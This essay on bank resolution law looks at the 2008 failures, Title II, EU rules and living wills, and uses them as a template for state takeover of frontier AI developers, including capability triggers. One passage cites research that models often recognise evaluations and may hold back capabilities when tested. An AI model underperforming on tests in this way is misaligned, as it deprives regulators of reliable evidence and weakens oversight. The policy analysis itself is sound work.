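# Bank resolution regimes as a template for planned state takeover of AI developers

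## How the failures of 2008 led to resolution regimes

A bank resolution regime is a set of laws that lets a public authority take over a failing bank and restructure it or wind it up outside the ordinary bankruptcy courts. Regulators call this process "resolution". Most countries with large economies passed such laws after the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009. During the crisis, governments had rescued some firms, seized others and let one very large one go bankrupt, often with no more than a weekend to decide. The new laws settled in advance who may step in, on what grounds, with which powers, and at whose expense.

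More recently, writers on AI policy have asked whether governments need something similar for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Proposals exist, but no government appears to have enacted one. The bank regimes are the obvious place to look for a model, but they address a rather specific problem, which is clearest in the firms that failed.

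### Why bankruptcy suits a bank badly

An ordinary company that cannot pay its debts goes to court. Under Chapter 11 of the US Bankruptcy Code, a stay stops creditors from collecting, the managers usually remain in charge, and the company negotiates a plan on which the creditors vote. This takes months or years, which an airline can survive because its planes keep flying in the meantime.

The Congressional Research Service's *Regulatory Reform 10 Years After the Financial Crisis* attributes the difficulty of handling a failing bank to two features of finance. Banks run mostly on borrowed money, and much of the borrowing is short-term while the assets are long-term loans that nobody can sell quickly at a good price. A creditor who suspects trouble therefore does best to ask for the money back before the others do. If enough creditors do this, the bank has to sell its assets cheaply, which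 can make a solvent bank insolvent within days. Banks also hold deposits with one another and trade with one another, so losses spread from one bank to others.

When a firm files for bankruptcy, an automatic stay stops most creditors from collecting what they are owed, but it does not bind the holders of derivatives and certain other financial contracts. These counterparties may end their contracts, work out what the firm owes them and sell the collateral they hold. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures American bank deposits and takes over failed banks, accepts that the exemption works well in most cases. But the FDIC (2011) worried that if a very large firm failed, its counterparties would all sell similar collateral into the same falling market.

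Bankruptcy can also leave a bank or broker unable to operate when markets open the next morning, when customers need it to make payments, settle trades and hold their securities. A bankrupt firm needs new loans to keep operating, but these require a willing lender and a court's approval, and a collapsing financial firm can't count on getting either.

The United States had long exempted its deposit-taking banks from this procedure. The FDIC normally begins its final preparations 90 to 100 days before an insured bank is expected to fail. It gathers information, values the assets and invites other banks to bid under confidentiality agreements. On the day of failure, the bank's regulator closes it, the FDIC becomes receiver (the public officer who replaces the management and winds up or transfers the firm), and the winning bidder immediately takes over the deposits and many of the assets. If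 no buyer is ready, the FDIC can run a temporary "bridge" bank until it finds one. Insured depositors should hardly notice the change. But in 2008 this process covered only insured banks, not investment banks, insurers or the holding companies at the top of financial groups, and two of the worst failures that September were among these uncovered firms.

### Four failures

In March 2008 the Federal Reserve helped JPMorgan Chase buy Bear Stearns, an investment bank, by lending roughly $29 billion to a new company that bought some of Bear's mortgage assets. Six months later Lehman Brothers, a larger investment bank, ran short of funding, but officials told possible buyers that they would not provide public money. One of those buyers, Bank of America, bought Merrill Lynch instead. Another, Barclays, could not get British approval in time. Lehman's holding company filed for bankruptcy early on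 Monday 15 September.

Fleming and Sarkar report in *The Failure Resolution of Lehman Brothers* that Lehman's managers had avoided planning for bankruptcy, partly because they still hoped for a partner and partly because they thought that planning for failure would bring it on. They hired bankruptcy lawyers five days before the filing. The group had 209 registered subsidiaries in 21 countries, and creditors eventually claimed about $1.2 trillion. It was also party to more than 900,000 derivative trades. The holding company had guaranteed nearly all of them, so its filing counted as a default even where the subsidiary that had made the trade was not yet bankrupt. By 13 November 2008, 733,000 of the trades had ended, but by September 2010 the estate had settled only 46 percent of the contracts.

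The damage outside Lehman came faster. One money market fund, the $62 billion Reserve Primary Fund, held $785 million of Lehman's short-term debt. Its investors asked for about $40 billion back within two days, and investors pulled roughly $310 billion out of American money funds that week, which led the Treasury to announce a temporary guarantee for the whole industry. At Lehman's American brokerage, creditors seized $468 million of customer assets that the law should have protected, after the main securities depository reversed transfers it had already made. Customers waited until February 2009 for a court to correct this. The brokerage still did better than the rest of the group because public loans kept it running. Although the government had refused to rescue Lehman, the Federal Reserve lent the brokerage between $20 billion and $28 billion a day until Barclays could take over the funding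 and then the business.

The runs and the mass termination of contracts are matters of record, but it is harder to say how much value the bankruptcy itself destroyed. The court-appointed examiner put the loss at up to $75 billion, though Fleming and Sarkar also note a contrary view that the derivatives losses were small because counterparties had first overstated some of their claims. Liberty Street Economics' *Creditor Recovery in Lehman's Bankruptcy* (2019) puts outside creditors' recovery at about 31 percent, against the estate's first estimate of 16 percent. Most of that improvement came from rising asset prices, and the money arrived years late. The FDIC maintained that creditors would have recovered 97 cents on the dollar under the law Congress passed in 2010, according to Business Record's *FDIC*, a short news item. A chapter in the Hoover Institution's *Bankruptcy Not Bailout* (2012)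 faulted the FDIC's exercise for numerous overoptimistic assumptions. The figure also deserves some suspicion because it is an agency's estimate of what its own new powers would have achieved.

AIG, then the largest American insurer, got the opposite treatment a day later. One of its subsidiaries had sold credit default swaps, which work like insurance policies on debts, and many of those debts rested on subprime mortgages. As the mortgages lost value, the buyers of the swaps demanded cash. According to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit's opinion in *Starr International Company, Inc. v. United States* (2017), AIG told the Federal Reserve Bank of New York on Friday 12 September that it needed $13 billion to $18 billion, and over the weekend the need grew to more than $75 billion. On Tuesday the Federal Reserve invoked section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act, which allowed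 it to lend to almost anyone in "unusual and exigent circumstances".

The Federal Reserve (2008) announced harsh terms that evening. AIG could borrow up to $85 billion for two years at 8.5 percentage points above the interbank rate, with all its assets as security. The government would receive 79.9 percent of the equity and a veto over dividends. The Treasury Secretary also required AIG to replace its chief executive. The directors, with one dissent, accepted the terms because they thought bankruptcy would be worse.

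Public support for AIG grew to $182.3 billion, and the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Receives Payment From Its Final Sale of AIG Common Stock* reports that the government had recovered all of it, plus $22.7 billion, by December 2012. Starr International, a large shareholder, sued over the government's equity stake, and in 2015 the trial court held that section 13(3) gave the central bank no power to take it. The court awarded no money, reasoning that the shares would have been worth nothing without the loan. In 2017 the appeals court threw out the ruling because the claim belonged to AIG and not to its shareholders, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2018, as SCOTUSblog's *Starr International Company Inc. v. United States* records. The courts therefore never settled whether the government could lawfully take equity in exchange for the loan, which was the largest ever made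 under section 13(3) and the only one for which it took equity. A government that improvises a takeover risks similar legal uncertainty even when the company's board agrees to the terms.

In Britain the same gap in the law had appeared a year earlier. Depositors ran on Northern Rock, a mortgage bank, in September 2007. The Treasury gave the bank financial assistance to keep the wider system stable, and then had to handle a restructuring that the National Audit Office (2009) described as unusual and highly complex. The government looked for a solution for five months before choosing public ownership, which required a new statute. The Banking (Special Provisions) Act received Royal Assent on 21 February 2008 (HM Treasury, *Banking (Special Provisions) Act 2008 Explanatory Notes*, 2008). Ministers used it the same day to make the order that transferred Northern Rock, which took effect the next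 day (HM Treasury, *The Northern Rock plc Transfer Order 2008*, 2008).

That last step was quick, but the Treasury had been badly unprepared. "The Treasury must never again be so ill-prepared", the chairman of a parliamentary committee said in the UK Parliament's *Report looks at nationalisation of Northern Rock* (2009). The government later split the bank in two and sold the healthy half to Virgin Money for £747 million in November 2011, as Public Finance's *NAO backs Northern Rock sale* (2012) reported. The National Audit Office thought that no alternative would have been much better, but it also warned in *The creation and sale of Northern Rock plc* that taxpayers could face a net cost of about £2 billion.

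Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy American mortgages from lenders and guarantee securities based on them, differed from the earlier cases because the government already had the legal power to take them over. Congress had created a new regulator for them in July 2008, the Federal Housing Finance Agency, with power to act as conservator. A conservator controls a firm and keeps it running, with no commitment to wind it up. The agency took control of both companies in the first week of September. *The Orderly Liquidation Authority* (Massman 2014) puts the Treasury's support at up to $100 billion for each company. The mortgage market kept working, but the conservatorship had no fixed end, and both companies were still in it in September 2025, seventeen years later. When Congress wrote its general law on failing financial firms in 2010, it ruled out conservatorship.

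### The parts that the new laws share

Britain replaced its emergency statute with the Banking Act 2009, a permanent regime that put the Bank of England in charge of carrying out resolutions. In the United States, Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the Orderly Liquidation Authority, extended something like the FDIC's bank procedure to other financial companies. In 2011 the Financial Stability Board, an international body of finance ministries, central banks and regulators, published its *Key Attributes of Effective Resolution Regimes*, a common standard for national laws. National regimes differ in detail but have much the same parts.

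The law names an authority to plan and carry out resolutions, so that it can hire staff and rehearse before any bank is in trouble. It also sets a trigger, the condition that permits or requires the authority to act. Under Title II, this condition includes a finding that the company is in default or in danger of default, so officials can act before the cash runs out. The law also requires large firms to write "living wills" that describe how someone could wind them down without wider damage. Lehman's managers had thought such a plan too dangerous to put on paper.

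The powers follow fairly closely from what went wrong in 2008. Under Title II, the FDIC can move the parts of a firm that must keep working into a temporary bridge company that it controls, leaving shareholders and many creditors with claims on what remains. It can also move derivative contracts to the bridge company, and the counterparties may not end them merely because the firm has failed. It dismisses the directors and executives responsible. The Treasury can lend the FDIC money in the meantime, and the rest of the industry must repay whatever the firm's assets do not cover. Many regimes also allow bail-in, in which the authority writes down debt or turns it into shares.

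Because these powers interfere so drastically with private property, they come with safeguards: a legal order in which creditors bear losses, some form of court review, and the principle that no creditor should end up worse off than in an ordinary liquidation. Whether these safeguards are strong enough is disputed. The U.S. Treasury's *Orderly Liquidation Authority and Bankruptcy Reform* (2018) criticized Title II for leaving the FDIC too free to treat similar creditors differently, and proposed that a bankruptcy judge decide their claims, but it recommended keeping Title II as a last resort. The last common part is cooperation between countries, without which each national authority is likely to seize whatever assets lie within its borders.

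A more basic objection is that resolution can handle one firm's collapse but does little about a fault that many firms share. Massman cites the argument that the crisis came from investors everywhere losing faith in mortgage securities at once, and that no orderly takeover of a single firm could have stopped it. Paul Volcker, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, likewise questioned whether the procedure could cope with several large failures at the same time.

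### What an AI developer consists of

Lawmakers wrote these regimes for banks, so we have to infer what they would mean for an AI developer, starting from what such a company has.

A bank's loan is a claim on a particular borrower, and an authority can legally reassign that claim by order. An AI developer's central asset is its model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up a model. Weights are files, and a copy works as well as the original, so an authority that takes over a developer gets the weights on the developer's servers but has no guarantee that they are the only set.

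Running the weights takes many specialised chips in data centres. Some developers, including Google, own their chips, but most rent the bulk of their computing capacity from cloud companies. A government that took over one of these developers would take on a lease and a large monthly bill. Staff would be even harder to keep. Almost all the employees of Lehman's American brokerage moved to Barclays with the business, but they had jobs there and little reason to object. Researchers who dislike a state takeover can resign, and they would take much of the knowledge of how to train and secure a model with them.

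The developer also holds training data and user records, and licences or privacy law may restrict what a new controller can do with either. Its customers include businesses that have built the model into their own products. A sudden shutdown could affect them like the failure of a payment system, though less so if they can switch quickly to a competitor. These relationships depend on contracts, and any contract that lets the other side leave on insolvency or a change of control could cause a smaller version of what happened to Lehman's derivatives.

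A state might plan to take over an AI developer in response to three kinds of event. The first is insolvency, when the developer cannot pay its debts as they fall due or owes more than it owns. Lawmakers built the bank regimes for this event. The second is a serious safety failure, when the developer's model, or its handling of the model, has caused or nearly caused grave harm and the developer cannot show that it can prevent a repetition. The third is a model capability that a public authority judges too dangerous for any private company to control, even if the developer is solvent and has done nothing wrong.

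## What triggers a takeover

The trigger in a resolution law is hard to set, because losses spread if officials wait too long, but acting too early means seizing a business that might have recovered. American and European lawmakers have chosen different triggers and given officials very different amounts of discretion.

### The capital ladder of 1991

In 1991 the US Congress's auditor, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reviewed how regulators had handled 72 cases of unsafe banking. GAO's *Bank Supervision* concluded that regulators should have acted more forcefully in 37 of the cases, and it proposed a "tripwire system" that would require them to do so. That December Congress passed its own version, called "prompt corrective action", which applied only to insured banks.

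Under the law, what a regulator must do depends on how much capital a bank has. Capital is the owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors and creditors lose anything. Regulators use it to sort banks into five categories. Under the thresholds in GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011), a well-capitalised bank needed capital of at least 5 percent of its assets and also had to meet two ratios that weight assets by risk. A bank below 4 percent was undercapitalised, and one below 3 percent was significantly undercapitalised.

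Each step down in capital brings harsher treatment under the U.S. Code. An undercapitalised bank generally has 45 days to submit a plan for restoring its capital, and whether it can grow, open branches or start new lines of business depends on that plan. At the next step, the regulator must take at least one of several listed actions, such as making the bank sell shares or dismissing its executives. The bank also needs written permission to pay senior executives a bonus.

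The lowest capital category is "critically undercapitalised". Regulators must set its threshold at tangible equity of 2 percent of total assets or higher. Tangible equity excludes most assets that could not be sold to pay depositors, such as goodwill. Within 90 days of a bank falling into this category, the regulator must appoint a receiver or, if the FDIC agrees, a conservator. It may do something else only if it documents why this would work better and the FDIC agrees, and this permission lapses after another 90 days unless the regulator makes the case again. The regulator must also appoint a receiver if the bank is still critically undercapitalised on average in the calendar quarter that begins 270 days after it entered the category. The only exception is for a bank that meets several tests of recovery and that the heads of both agencies certify as viable.

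Regulators can wait past the deadline, but only if they give written reasons and keep convincing a second agency. If they close the bank, they are following the statute, so the deadline reverses the usual incentive to delay.

The ladder's record is rather poor. Between January 2006 and September 2010, 569 banks fell to its lower steps, and 270 of them failed. GAO found that all 270 failures cost the deposit insurance fund money, and that the losses were about as large, relative to the banks' assets, as at failed banks that had never been on the ladder. Another 25 banks failed without ever being on it. These were the worst years for banks in two decades, and regulators told GAO that Congress had not designed the ladder for such a fast decline. The figures also don't show how much larger the losses would have been without it. But nearly half of the failures came within two quarters of the bank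 becoming undercapitalised, which left little time for restoration plans.

The main fault is that capital is a late signal. Loans go bad and earnings fall well before the accounts show a shortage of capital. In 1991 GAO, Congress's own auditor, called capital a lagging indicator shortly before Congress based the ladder on it. The problem was extreme in March 2023, when state regulators closed Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank. According to GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024), Silicon Valley Bank's parent had a main capital ratio of 12 percent at the end of 2022, above the average for banks of its size, and Signature's was 10 percent. Neither ratio was low enough to trigger the ladder, yet the FDIC put the cost of the two failures at $22.5 billion.

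GAO has asked Congress to add triggers based on other signs of trouble, such as interest rate risk, concentrated lending and poor management. FDIC officials saw some merit in this but warned that the next crisis might have different causes from past ones. The Federal Reserve had conceded much of GAO's case by 2011. American Banker's *GAO becomes bank ally in claiming regulators too focused on capital levels* quotes a Federal Reserve director as saying that the ladder did not prevent losses to the fund but did get hopeless banks closed promptly and consistently.

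### The Title II procedure

A takeover under Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act starts with a written recommendation rather than a numerical threshold. The U.S. Code's *Systemic risk determination* requires two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's governors and two-thirds of the FDIC's board to vote for the recommendation. If the firm is mainly a securities broker, the Securities and Exchange Commission votes in place of the FDIC, and for an insurer, the director of the Federal Insurance Office must approve. The recommendation has eight parts, including evaluations of why bankruptcy is not appropriate and how likely a private rescue is.

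The Treasury Secretary then decides, in consultation with the President, and must make seven findings:

- The firm is in default or in danger of default.
- Its failure under ordinary law would have serious adverse effects on US financial stability.
- No viable private alternative is available to prevent the default.
- The effect on creditors, counterparties and shareholders is appropriate, given what the takeover would do for financial stability.
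- The takeover would avoid or reduce the damage, taking into account the cost to the Treasury and the risk of encouraging recklessness elsewhere.
- A regulator has ordered the firm to convert any convertible debt that is subject to such an order.
- The firm is a "financial company" as the Act defines it.

A firm is in default or in danger of it if any of the following is true or likely: it enters bankruptcy, it loses substantially all its capital with no reasonable prospect of avoiding this, it owes more than it owns, or it cannot pay its debts in the normal course of business. Officials can therefore act on a forecast, which the capital ladder does not allow.

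If the firm's directors consent, the Secretary appoints the FDIC as receiver straight away. If they refuse, he must petition the federal district court in Washington under seal. The U.S. Code lets the firm oppose the petition at a closed hearing, but the judge may review only two of the seven findings, the danger of default and the firm's status as a financial company. The judge decides only whether those findings were "arbitrary and capricious", which means roughly whether the Secretary had a reasoned basis for them, not whether he was right. If the court has not ruled within 24 hours, the petition succeeds automatically. If the Secretary loses, he can amend the petition and refile it immediately.

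The firm has 30 days to appeal the same two findings, and no court may suspend the takeover in the meantime. Anyone who recklessly discloses the case risks a fine of $250,000 and five years in prison. The secrecy makes sense for a bank because news of the petition would start a run.

The Secretary must explain the decision to congressional leaders within 24 hours of the appointment, and GAO must review it later, but neither step can reverse the decision. In 2018, the U.S. Treasury thought this process gave the courts too small a role. It proposed that the judge review all seven findings, still under the deferential standard, and that Congress consider either a fuller hearing after the takeover or a fresh examination on appeal.

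None of this can apply to an AI developer. A company outside the banking system counts as a financial company only if at least 85 percent of its revenue comes from financial activities, and a developer earns its money from subscriptions and selling access to its models. Even if Congress dropped that test, the required finding of serious adverse effects covers only financial stability, so a model that helped attackers shut down a power grid would not meet it unless financial markets were also harmed. Even in and around banking, the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Sixth Report Pursuant to Section 202(e)* (2025) found significant gaps in how existing law handles mid-sized banks, financial technology companies and crypto firms in distress.

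### The European test

The European Union's Bank Recovery and Resolution Directive of 2014 requires authorities to make three findings before they put a bank into resolution. The bank must be failing or likely to fail. There must be no reasonable prospect that private measures or action by its supervisor would prevent the failure in time. Resolution must also be necessary in the public interest, meaning that ordinary insolvency proceedings would protect such things as payments, depositors and public money less well. A small failing bank can therefore be left to a liquidator instead.

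In the euro area, the European Central Bank usually decides whether a large bank is failing. The Single Resolution Board, the EU's resolution authority for such banks, decides the other two points and draws up the scheme. The scheme takes effect only if neither the European Commission nor the Council of national ministers objects within 24 hours. Courts can review the decision afterwards, but an appeal does not automatically suspend it.

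The Directive's definition of failure is wider than the American one. It covers insolvency, inability to pay debts and, with exceptions, a need for extraordinary public support. A bank also counts as failing if it has breached the conditions of its licence, or soon will, seriously enough to justify withdrawing the licence. This is the closest bank law comes to a safety trigger, since a licence can impose conditions on management and controls as well as finances. An AI law could use the same test only if developers needed a licence.

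### Why officials hesitate

The capital ladder guards against forbearance, the habit of giving a weak bank another quarter in the hope that it recovers. Title II requires several bodies to agree, mainly to prevent a hasty or political seizure. No firm had gone through Title II by mid-2025, so its weakness is harder to document. But a procedure that needs two supermajority votes and a cabinet member's approval could easily stall over a weekend, particularly if the officials voting also supervised the firm and would be admitting their own failure.

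We know more about how regulators use discretion in everyday supervision, where they have often acted too late. More than 80 percent of the failed banks in GAO's 2011 study had been on a regulator's watch list, for over a year on average. At Silicon Valley Bank, examiners had 17 open concerns by the end of 2019. They started an informal enforcement action in July 2022 and had not finished it when the bank failed eight months later. At Signature Bank, the FDIC recommended better liquidity planning in 2018 and took enforcement action the day before the bank closed.

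The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* (2023) attributed some of the delay at Silicon Valley Bank to a policy of requiring more proof from supervisors, which in some cases made them slower and less willing to escalate. Federal Reserve officials nevertheless defended loose criteria to GAO, saying that detailed ones could restrict examiners when a new kind of risk appeared. GAO also cited a report from the Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks. The report suggested using rules to set a minimum response and discretion to cover everything the rules miss.

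Basing early intervention on measures other than capital seems right, but it has proved difficult to put into practice. The Dodd-Frank Act told the Federal Reserve to write rules that did this. The Federal Reserve proposed a version in 2012, but Banking Dive reported that GAO was still criticising it in November 2024 for not finishing them. An AI law that left its thresholds to a later regulation could face the same delay.

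### What a capability threshold would measure

A capital ratio may lag behind the bank's actual condition, but people agree on how to calculate it. The American statute even specifies how to average a bank's assets over the business days in a period. No comparable conventions exist for a capability trigger, which depends on what an AI system can do.

Thresholds of this kind already exist. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes policies in which developers commit to particular safeguards once a model reaches a dangerous capability. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers are expected to define risk tiers by measurable capabilities, including at least one tier that no current model has reached, and to estimate when they will pass it. California's law SB 53 requires large developers to publish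 and follow a framework with such thresholds. In China, a voluntary framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI sets "yellow lines", which lead to more oversight when crossed, and "red lines", which can halt development or release. Crossing a threshold in these schemes leads to safeguards, reports or restrictions, and the developer usually measures whether its model has crossed one.

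OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, provided a test of this arrangement in September 2026, when *Path to Astra* (2026) identified GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its own safety framework. On 7 August, the company had said it "cannot rule out" that the model would reach this level, according to the Reuters report *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). A law would have to specify whether a takeover can begin when a developer cannot rule out that a model will reach the level, or only once the developer concludes that it has. In this case, the two statements were more than three weeks apart.

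The Axios article *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full capabilities. OpenAI began releasing Astra two days after rating it Critical. If the restrictions work, the public is exposed to less risk than the rating suggests. If capability alone triggered a takeover, the state would seize a company even when its safeguards were adequate. A takeover law should therefore require a separate finding about the company's control over the model.

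A model's score also depends partly on the software around it. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that runs the ARC-AGI-3 test of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, published two results for Astra on the same day. The model scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard harness, the program that presents the tasks and passes on the model's answers, and 99.9 percent with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working memory. The test measures problem-solving, not danger, but if a law set a threshold of, say, 80 percent on any test, the same model could fall above or below it depending on the harness.

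A statute could make test results comparable by naming one harness, the software that runs a model during a test. For a dangerous capability, though, the highest result from any harness is probably the relevant one, because an attacker would use the best tools available. Under that rule, a model could cross the takeover threshold months after its release because somebody built better software for it, even if the developer had changed nothing.

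Tests can also be too easy to measure the most capable models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR called values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. In June 2026 it gave three incompatible horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and did not regard them as robust. If a law set its threshold at 40 hours, no one could show that a model had crossed it, however capable the model was. Lawmakers would have to decide in advance what happens if the test is inconclusive, and whether the developer or the government bears the burden of that uncertainty.

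The most troubling evidence is that models can often tell when they are being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham and colleagues, 2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. The best model scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.92 for people. A model that recognises a test may not behave differently in it, and the models studied are now more than a year old. But if a model does hold back, a low score shows only that it did not display the capability, while a high score is still good evidence that it has it. A legal threshold should therefore give more weight to a high score than to a low one, and should not treat a low score as conclusive.

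Keeping the test secret, as with the classified benchmark under the American Executive Order 14409, makes it harder to train a model to the test but also harder for a court to check the result. Using several kinds of signal may help more. The MEWRS paper, a proposal for AI firms, combines trailing triggers, which respond to past harm, with forward-looking ones. The history of the capital ladder supports that combination and suggests that rigid rules are safest for steps short of a takeover. Crossing a threshold could automatically require an outside inspection or tighter security, with written reasons for any exception. The measurements are too unsettled to trigger a takeover automatically.

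### An illustrative AI trigger

The following illustrative design applies the Title II pattern to a hypothetical AI developer. The company is profitable, and its new model can find and exploit unknown flaws in the software that runs power grids. Intruders have twice reached the servers that hold the model's weights, and the company has missed two deadlines for securing them. Its finances would not justify a takeover under the kind of test used for banks.

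Two bodies would have to recommend a takeover, each by a two-thirds vote. One would be a technical regulator that tests models. The other would depend on the danger, much as Title II uses different agencies for brokers and insurers. It would be a cybersecurity agency in this case, or a public health agency if the model could help someone make a pathogen. Their written recommendation would include the test results and the company's reply, and explain why a narrower order would not be enough.

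A cabinet minister would then decide, after consulting the head of government, and would have to find that:

- The company is a covered developer, under a definition that a judge can check from records, such as the computing power used in its largest training run.
- The model has a capability named in the law, according to a test procedure fixed beforehand.
- The company has failed to keep the model secure or under control, as shown by incidents or failed inspections.
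- Serious harm to people outside the company is likely if its present managers stay in charge.
- No narrower order, such as withdrawing the model or moving the weights to safer servers, would prevent the harm in time.
- A takeover would actually reduce the danger, given that copies of the weights may exist elsewhere and that key staff may resign.
- The effect on owners, creditors and customers is appropriate, including any compensation.

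A judge could reasonably review the first three findings in a single day. Training records would show whether the law covers the company. On capability, the judge could check whether the agencies tested the right version of the model, followed the fixed procedure and considered the company's objections. The third finding rests on security logs and missed deadlines, which are ordinary evidence. A judge could not decide in a day whether the test measures danger or how likely an attack on the grid is. Those questions would go to a full hearing within, say, 30 days, where the court could end the takeover, much as the Treasury suggested for Title II. This remedy might work better for a developer than for a bank, whose depositors may have left by then, though a developer could also lose its researchers in that month.

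Two details of the American procedure would need to change. Under Title II, the firm gets notice before the hearing, which is fairly safe because a bank cannot move its loan book overnight. A developer could copy its weights in that time, so the notice would have to come with an order freezing them, and officials would already have to be in place to enforce it. Under Title II, the takeover is also approved automatically if the court has not ruled within 24 hours, which goes too far when the evidence is this uncertain. Instead, the government could get temporary custody of the weights and servers at that point, while the company kept its owners and board until a judge decided.

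## Living wills since 2011: who writes the plan

Officials who have a day to decide on a takeover do not have time to learn how the company works. Banking law therefore requires a resolution plan, or living will, while the bank is still healthy. In the United States, the bank writes the plan and regulators can reject it. In the European Union, the resolution authority writes it using information the bank supplies.

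### The American model

Section 165(d) of the Dodd-Frank Act required large bank holding companies, originally those with at least $50 billion in assets, to submit plans for their own "rapid and orderly resolution". The plan has to work in an ordinary bankruptcy court, without Title II, but neither a bankruptcy judge nor a receiver has to follow it (Suska 2016, *Reappraising Dodd-Frank’s Living Will Regime*). The firm writes the plan to show regulators that it could fail without wider damage, and is supposed to change anything about itself that would prevent this.

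The Federal Reserve and the FDIC issued the detailed rule in November 2011 and replaced it in 2019. *Resolution Plans* (2019), the current text in the government's online code of regulations (eCFR), requires the largest banks to identify their "critical operations", whose failure would threaten American financial stability. Regulators can add to a bank's list. The bank must then show which subsidiaries these operations depend on and how those subsidiaries would get capital and cash during a bankruptcy.

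The rule also requires the bank to plan for a failure during a severe recession without assuming extraordinary support from any government. Its directors must approve the plan, and the bank has 45 days to notify regulators of a major merger or a fundamental change of strategy.

According to Suska, the confidential versions of the plans reportedly run to tens of thousands of pages, which regulators search by keyword, and JPMorgan Chase claimed to have more than a thousand employees working on its plan. The public sections are usually 15 to 30 pages long.

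If both agencies find that a plan is "not credible" or would not lead to an orderly bankruptcy, they give the bank a deadline to fix it. If the bank misses the deadline, the agencies may raise its capital or liquidity requirements or restrict its growth and activities. After two more years, they may make it sell parts of the business, even if it is profitable. Neither Congress nor the 2011 rule defined "credible".

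### The reviews from 2012 to 2026

The first plans arrived in 2012. William Dudley, then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, said they confirmed that large firms were a long way from being able to go bankrupt without major disruption.

The second round also went badly. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies provide feedback on second round resolution plans of "First-Wave" filers* (2014) described two common faults in the plans of 11 large banks. The banks had made unrealistic or poorly supported assumptions about how customers, trading partners and regulators would behave, and they had failed to make, or even identify, the structural changes needed for an orderly bankruptcy. The FDIC found all 11 plans not credible, but the Federal Reserve did not join that finding, so no bank faced a sanction. The two agencies did agree on what the banks had to work on by July 2015, including simpler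 legal structures and the ability to produce reliable information quickly.

In April 2016 the Federal Reserve and the FDIC jointly rejected the plans of five of the eight largest American banks: Bank of America, Bank of New York Mellon, JPMorgan Chase, State Street and Wells Fargo. The FDIC alone rejected Goldman Sachs's plan, and the Federal Reserve alone rejected Morgan Stanley's, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies announce determinations and provide feedback on resolution plans* (2016). Only Citigroup avoided a rejection from either agency.

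This time the agencies published their letters to the banks, and Suska gives examples from the one to JPMorgan. The bank's model for estimating its cash needs after a bankruptcy filing covered only seven days. It did not account for the possibility that foreign governments would freeze money held by subsidiaries. The bank also had not analysed how to unwind its trades if major counterparties unexpectedly refused to deal with it. These faults are specific and checkable, and a bank that corrected them would be easier to wind down even if nobody ever consulted its plan.

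Four of the five banks had fixed their deficiencies by the October deadline. Wells Fargo had fixed only one of its three. The other two concerned its legal structure and the services its subsidiaries shared. According to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies announce determinations on October resolution plan submissions* (2016), Wells Fargo could not establish international bank entities or acquire any non-bank subsidiary, and if its next attempt also failed, the agencies would cap its non-bank and broker-dealer assets. These restrictions kept the bank from becoming harder to wind down but did not affect its existing customers.

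Regulators have asked for less since then. Congress amended section 165(d) in 2018, and the requirement now generally applies to banks with at least $250 billion in assets. The Federal Register's *Resolution Plans Required* (2019) sorted firms into filing groups and provided for waivers and shorter "targeted" plans. The largest banks now file every two years, alternating between full and targeted plans, and other covered banks file every three years.

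The grades have also mostly improved. In the eight largest banks' 2021 plans, the agencies found a shortcoming only at Citigroup, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies announce results of resolution plan review* (2022). They found weaknesses in four banks' 2023 plans but disagreed about how serious Citigroup's was. The FDIC called it a "deficiency", which could undermine the plan, while the Federal Reserve called it a "shortcoming", which only raises questions about whether the plan is feasible. When the agencies disagree, the milder finding applies, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies announce results of resolution plan review* (2024). The Federal Reserve's *Agencies publish resolution plan feedback letters* (May 2026) reports no shortcomings or deficiencies in the 2025 plans of the eight largest American banks and 56 foreign ones.

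A clean result could mean that the banks are better prepared or that the regulators have become easier to satisfy. There is some evidence for both. The Federal Reserve and FDIC's *Resolution Plan Assessment Framework and Firm Determinations (2016)* lists real changes the banks had already made by then. Many had rewritten contracts with key suppliers so that services would continue as long as the bank kept paying, and many had made sure that subsidiaries could go on using shared services. But Moore & Van Allen's *A lighter supervisory touch but not a lower bar* describes the 2026 letters as a possible move away from common benchmarks towards a review tailored to each bank. Without a common benchmark, it is harder to compare grades from one year to another.

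### Plans written by the authority

In the European Union, banks draft recovery plans and resolution authorities prepare resolution plans, as EU Monitor describes. A recovery plan sets out how the bank's managers would rescue it themselves, for example by selling a business. The resolution plan covers what the authority would do if they failed and lost control of the bank.

The Single Resolution Board writes the resolution plans for the largest banks in the euro area. Each plan describes the banking group and the actions that officials may take if the group meets the conditions for resolution. The Board relies heavily on the banks for information because they know their own structure best. The Bank of England likewise writes the plans for British banks.

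A bank knows which subsidiary employs the people who run its payment system, while the authority knows how it would use its own powers and what other banks are planning. If three banks each intend to sell their brokerage to the same buyer, only someone who reads all three plans will notice. The American plans of 2013 went wrong in predicting what customers, counterparties and regulators would do, which one would expect a bank to know less about.

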